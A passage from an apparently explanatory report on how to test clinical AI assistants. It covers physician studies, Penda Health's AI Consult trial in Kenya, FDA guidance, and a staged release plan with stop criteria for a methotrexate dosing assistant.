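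The test with people should measure what participants do, because someone can repeat "once a week" correctly and still count out the wrong tablets. For example, each participant could get a box of dummy 2.5 mg tablets, a prescription for 15 mg a week and an empty seven-day pill organiser. After talking to the assistant, they fill the organiser. The correct result is six tablets in one compartment and none in the others. A control group does the same task using the leaflet from the box instead of the assistant.

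### Physicians who ignore good advice

Doctors know which symptoms matter, so they should lose less information than patients do. NOHARM's randomised study tested this in April 2026 with 101 US physicians in general fields such as family and internal medicine. Each wrote management plans for six of the benchmark's cases, two under each of three conditions:

| Condition | What the physician could use | Responses |
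|---|---|---|
| Conventional resources | Internet search and medical references, but no AI tools | 202 |
| AI-assisted | A chat window with GPT-5.4 | 202 |
| Any resource | Anything, including commercial medical AI tools | 202 |

In this crossover design, every physician works under every condition, so a few unusually good doctors in one group cannot distort the comparison. Wu and colleagues varied the order of the conditions and scored the plans with the same rubrics and grading program they used for the models.

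Physicians scored higher in both conditions that allowed AI, but only 72 of the 101 ever messaged the assistant provided, and those who did sent an average of 1.8 messages per case. Sending more messages wasn't associated with a better score. The gap was larger when Wu and colleagues compared plans by whether the physician had used AI, but this comparison is weaker evidence because physicians chose when to use it and may have used it more on certain kinds of cases.

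The assisted physicians still scored below many of the AI systems working alone. One reason, seen in the transcripts, is that physicians often left GPT-5.4's appropriate suggestions out of their plans. The physicians also thought of appropriate actions that GPT-5.4 had missed. If they had added all its suggestions to their own plans, the combined plans would have scored higher than both the plans they actually wrote and GPT-5.4.

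Part of the gap between physicians and models may come from the scoring. The grading program is strict about unstated actions, which probably lowers busy doctors' scores more than models' scores. The physicians were also volunteers writing plans for cases on a screen, so their plans did not affect any patients. The improvement from AI is more trustworthy than the gap because it compares plans written by the same physicians.

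The study doesn't isolate what happens when the assistant is wrong. A physician who ignores good advice may also ignore bad advice, which would make the assistant less useful but safer. Researchers can test this by planting a few errors in the assistant's suggestions, such as daily methotrexate for arthritis, and counting how many reach the physician's final plan. This is safe with invented patients if the researchers explain the errors afterwards.

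### Stages of testing in real care

McKinney and colleagues describe three levels of evidence: tests on old data, silent use, and a randomised comparison with routine care. Supervised use belongs between silent use and the randomised comparison, and monitoring continues as long as anyone uses the system.

| Stage | What happens | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent running | The model answers real questions, but no patient or treating clinician sees the answers | Errors on real, messy input; delays and missing data | Whether anyone would follow the answers |
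| Supervised use | A clinician checks each answer before it affects care | Which answers clinicians change, ignore or accept too easily | Whether patients do better than without it |
| Randomised comparison | Chance decides who gets the system and who gets usual care | The average effect on decisions and health | Very rare harms, or effects after the trial ends |
| Monitoring | The system is in routine use and staff look for problems | Rare errors, and changes after an update | What would have happened without the system |

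Silent running takes little effort because nobody has to change how they work. A hospital could have the model draft a reply to every medication question that its pharmacists already answer, then compare the drafts with the pharmacists' answers. The main risk is that the hospital will skip the next stages if the drafts look good. Silent running would have missed most of what went wrong in the Oxford trial, because no user reads the model's replies.

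### What happened in Kenyan clinics

Penda Health, which runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, has tested a tool called AI Consult in several of these stages. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who have three years of training and often work without a doctor to consult. AI Consult uses GPT-4o to check the officers' notes for mistakes.

In the original version of the tool, clinicians pressed a button to get feedback. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness et al., 2025) describes a safety audit of 100 randomly chosen cases. Penda's own quality team rated 85 responses as good or outstanding and 14 as neutral, and one case had too little documentation to judge. The team found no harmful responses, but by the rule of three, finding none in 99 cases is compatible with a true rate as high as about 3%. Penda has more than 1,000 visits a day, so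 that rate could mean about 30 harmful responses a day if clinicians used the tool at every visit.

Clinicians used the earlier tool in only about 60% of visits and often didn't act on its correct advice. Penda therefore built a version that checks the notes automatically and shows a green, yellow or red signal. Clinicians have to acknowledge a red signal before continuing.

Testing the tool with clinicians exposed problems that a benchmark would not have found. In early tests, the check ran when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy. By then the clinician had often explained the plan and felt awkward about changing it. Another version could get stuck in a loop, because acknowledging one red alert triggered a new check on unfinished notes. Penda also had to make the alerts about missing medical history more lenient, because clinicians were getting too many to act on.

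#### Fewer errors in the notes

Korom and colleagues then compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without the tool. Independent physicians who read the notes found 16% fewer diagnostic errors in the AI group, or about one fewer for every 18 visits, and 13% fewer treatment errors. When GPT-4.1 graded the visits instead, the reductions were 19% and 22%, so relying on the model's grading would have shown a larger benefit than the physicians found.

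The physicians judged care from written notes, and AI Consult prompts clinicians to complete their notes, so some of the apparent improvement in care could be better record-keeping. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group said they weren't feeling better, not a significant difference. The research team included staff from Penda and OpenAI.

#### No clear benefit for patients

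A randomised trial followed in 2025. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, 2026) randomly assigned 103 clinical officers in 16 clinics to work with or without AI Consult. They enrolled 9,691 patients and had experts decide whether each patient's treatment had failed within 14 days.

Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients in the AI group (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 in the control group (2.0%). After adjustment for the clinic and the clinician, however, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 45% lower to 8% higher. The adjustment matters because the groups were uneven across clinics, one of which had 329 patients in the AI group and 24 in the control group. A result that changes direction after a reasonable adjustment is weak evidence either way, and Agweyu and colleagues conclude that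 any benefit is probably modest.

Reviewers who read 2,000 of the notes were more likely to find the diagnosis and treatment plan appropriate in the AI group. But antibiotic prescribing for fever barely changed, nor did the diagnosis of high blood pressure or malnutrition change much. Penda would have missed this and could have reported a clear success if it had measured only the quality of the notes.

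An expert panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts from the trial and judged 91.8% of them definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, and 4.2% somewhat or clearly unsafe or inappropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases and partly in 57.3%. The panel thought their decision about whether to follow it was justified in only 28.4%. As in the NOHARM study, much of the good advice seems to have had no effect on care.

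An average can hide large benefits for a few people. Michigan Public (2026) interviewed a clinical officer who credits the tool with prompting her to catch an infant's heart defect. She told the station she would have sent the child home on any other day. One case is a good reason to keep studying the tool, but it can't show how often alerts help or mislead clinicians.

#### What the trial says about rare harm

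Six patients died and 27 went to hospital during the trial. Independent reviewers judged that the tool had caused none of these events. The paper's abstract calls the assistance "safe", but its discussion warns that the trial was too small to detect rare, severe harms.

If no harmful events occur among 4,693 patients, the rule of three gives a rough upper limit of about 0.06% on their true rate. At 1,000 visits a day, that rate would mean four or five serious events a week. The real limit is higher, because patients who saw the same clinician aren't independent. Agweyu and colleagues cite a calculation that detecting modest differences in rare events would take more than 100,000 patients.

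### What US regulators ask for

Engineers distinguish verification, which shows that software meets its specification, from validation, which shows that it works for its intended use. The "daily" methotrexate answer can meet a specification that covers only the form of the reply. Adding "never recommends more than one dose a week for arthritis" makes the specification much better, but meeting it still doesn't show that patients who use the assistant take the drug correctly.

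In the United States, the evidence a developer needs depends first on whether the software is legally a medical device. A 2016 law excludes some software that supports health professionals' decisions, but an assistant that tells patients how to take methotrexate probably couldn't rely on that exclusion. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explains how it interprets the exclusion in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), which replaced a 2022 version, according to Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026). The FDA guidance also confirms that the agency's existing policies still apply to device software for patients and caregivers.

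The FDA has not decided what evidence it wants for devices that use generative AI. In August 2026, it published a discussion paper asking for comments on how to assess their risk, evaluate them before sale and monitor them afterwards (FDA, 2026). Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, points out that the discussion paper is neither draft nor final guidance, so its proposals aren't requirements.

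Under the FDA's discussion paper, riskier software would need more evidence. According to Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), the FDA's paper rates software on how independently it acts and how bad the consequences of a wrong output could be. A methotrexate assistant wouldn't act by itself, but it would direct the patient's actions, and a wrong answer could kill. It would therefore need more evidence than a tool that offers general information about arthritis.

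The law firm Katten describes a proposed "competency assessment", loosely modelled on how physicians train, with a non-clinical part based on benchmarks and a clinical part that confirms the results. Most of the methods in the earlier sections would fit the non-clinical part. A developer who used only those methods would have an incomplete case under this proposal, even with high scores.

Developers have less written guidance on clinical evidence than they did a year ago. In January 2026, FDA withdrew its 2017 guidance on the clinical evaluation of medical software, according to Sheppard Mullin's *"Deregulation" on the Menu* (2026). RAPS, a society of regulatory specialists, reports in *GenAI* that the discussion paper has drawn more than 500 comments with conflicting advice.

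The FDA is also letting some products reach patients earlier. MedTech Dive describes a pilot programme, TEMPO, that exempts companies from the usual authorisation before sale while they collect data from real use. Such data can reveal problems that a small trial would miss, but without a comparison group it will be hard to tell whether patients improved because of the product.

### Whether to release the methotrexate assistant

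Suppose a hospital wants to offer patients an assistant that answers written questions about methotrexate. Before seeing any test results, the hospital should write down which results would stop the release, because a team that has spent a year on a product will find reasons to excuse a single bad answer. The thresholds below are illustrative, and the hospital's pharmacists and rheumatologists would have to set their own.

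| Stage | What the hospital must see | What stops the release |
|---|---|---|
| Tests without people | No instruction to take methotrexate more than once a week for arthritis in 3,000 independent cases; graders that catch planted versions of this error | One such instruction, or a grader that misses the planted ones |
| Test with volunteers | People fill the pill organiser at least as well as with the leaflet | More mistakes than with the leaflet, or anyone who fills it for daily use because of what the assistant wrote |
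| Silent running | Acceptable drafts for 1,000 real questions, including vague ones | A dangerous dose, or a failure to ask about the disease when the dose depends on it |
| Supervised use | Pharmacists correct the bad drafts before patients see them | Pharmacists approve a planted "daily" answer |
| Randomised comparison | Fewer dosing mistakes than with usual care, or another benefit with no sign of more mistakes | More dosing mistakes, or more patients who delay getting help |
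| Monitoring | Staff review flagged answers and a random sample of the rest | One confirmed instruction to take a weekly dose daily |

If a model gives a dangerous answer in the early stages, the developers can fix the cause and test again on new cases instead of ending the project.

The volunteer test needs enough people to rule out the assistant being meaningfully worse than the leaflet. Suppose 291 of 300 people fill the organiser correctly with the assistant (97%) and 282 of 300 with the leaflet (94%). The difference is three percentage points in the assistant's favour, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.3 points worse to 6.3 points better. The hospital can't be sure the assistant is better than the leaflet, but it can be fairly confident it isn't much worse.

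Supervision protects patients only if the supervisors notice mistakes. After approving 200 good drafts in a row, a pharmacist may start to skim. To check for this, the hospital can occasionally plant an error in the queue, with software that blocks the answer from reaching a patient even if the pharmacist approves it. If pharmacists miss the planted errors, requiring their approval for every answer gives false reassurance.

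For the randomised comparison, the hospital has to choose an outcome that is common enough to measure. This formula gives the approximate number of patients per group for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between two rates, *p₁* and *p₂*, at the usual 5% significance level:

```
patients per group = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²
```

If 2% of patients make a dosing mistake with usual care and the assistant halves that, the trial needs about 2,300 patients per group. A trial measuring overdose deaths would need about 470,000 per group if the assistant halved a death rate of 1 in 10,000. No hospital can run a trial that large, so the evidence on deaths has to come from dosing mistakes and later monitoring.

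The trial may well end like Penda's, with dosing mistakes at, say, 1.9% with the assistant and 2.0% without it. The hospital would then have no good evidence that the assistant prevents mistakes. It could still justify releasing the assistant if it answers patients at night, when the pharmacy is closed, and the trial rules out a meaningful increase in mistakes. If neither is true, the leaflet and a phone number serve patients better.

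After release, the pharmacy can use its records to spot dosing errors. A four-week supply of 15 mg doses is 24 tablets, so a patient who takes six a day instead of six a week will run out in four days. Software can flag anyone who requests a refill that early, and a pharmacist can phone them the same day. The hospital should also repeat the earlier tests whenever the developer changes the underlying model, because the trial's results apply only to the version it tested.

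One named person needs the authority to switch the assistant off without waiting for a committee. If a patient receives an instruction to take a weekly dose daily, the named person should switch the assistant off immediately. Staff should then search every answer since the last update for the same mistake and phone the patients who received it.
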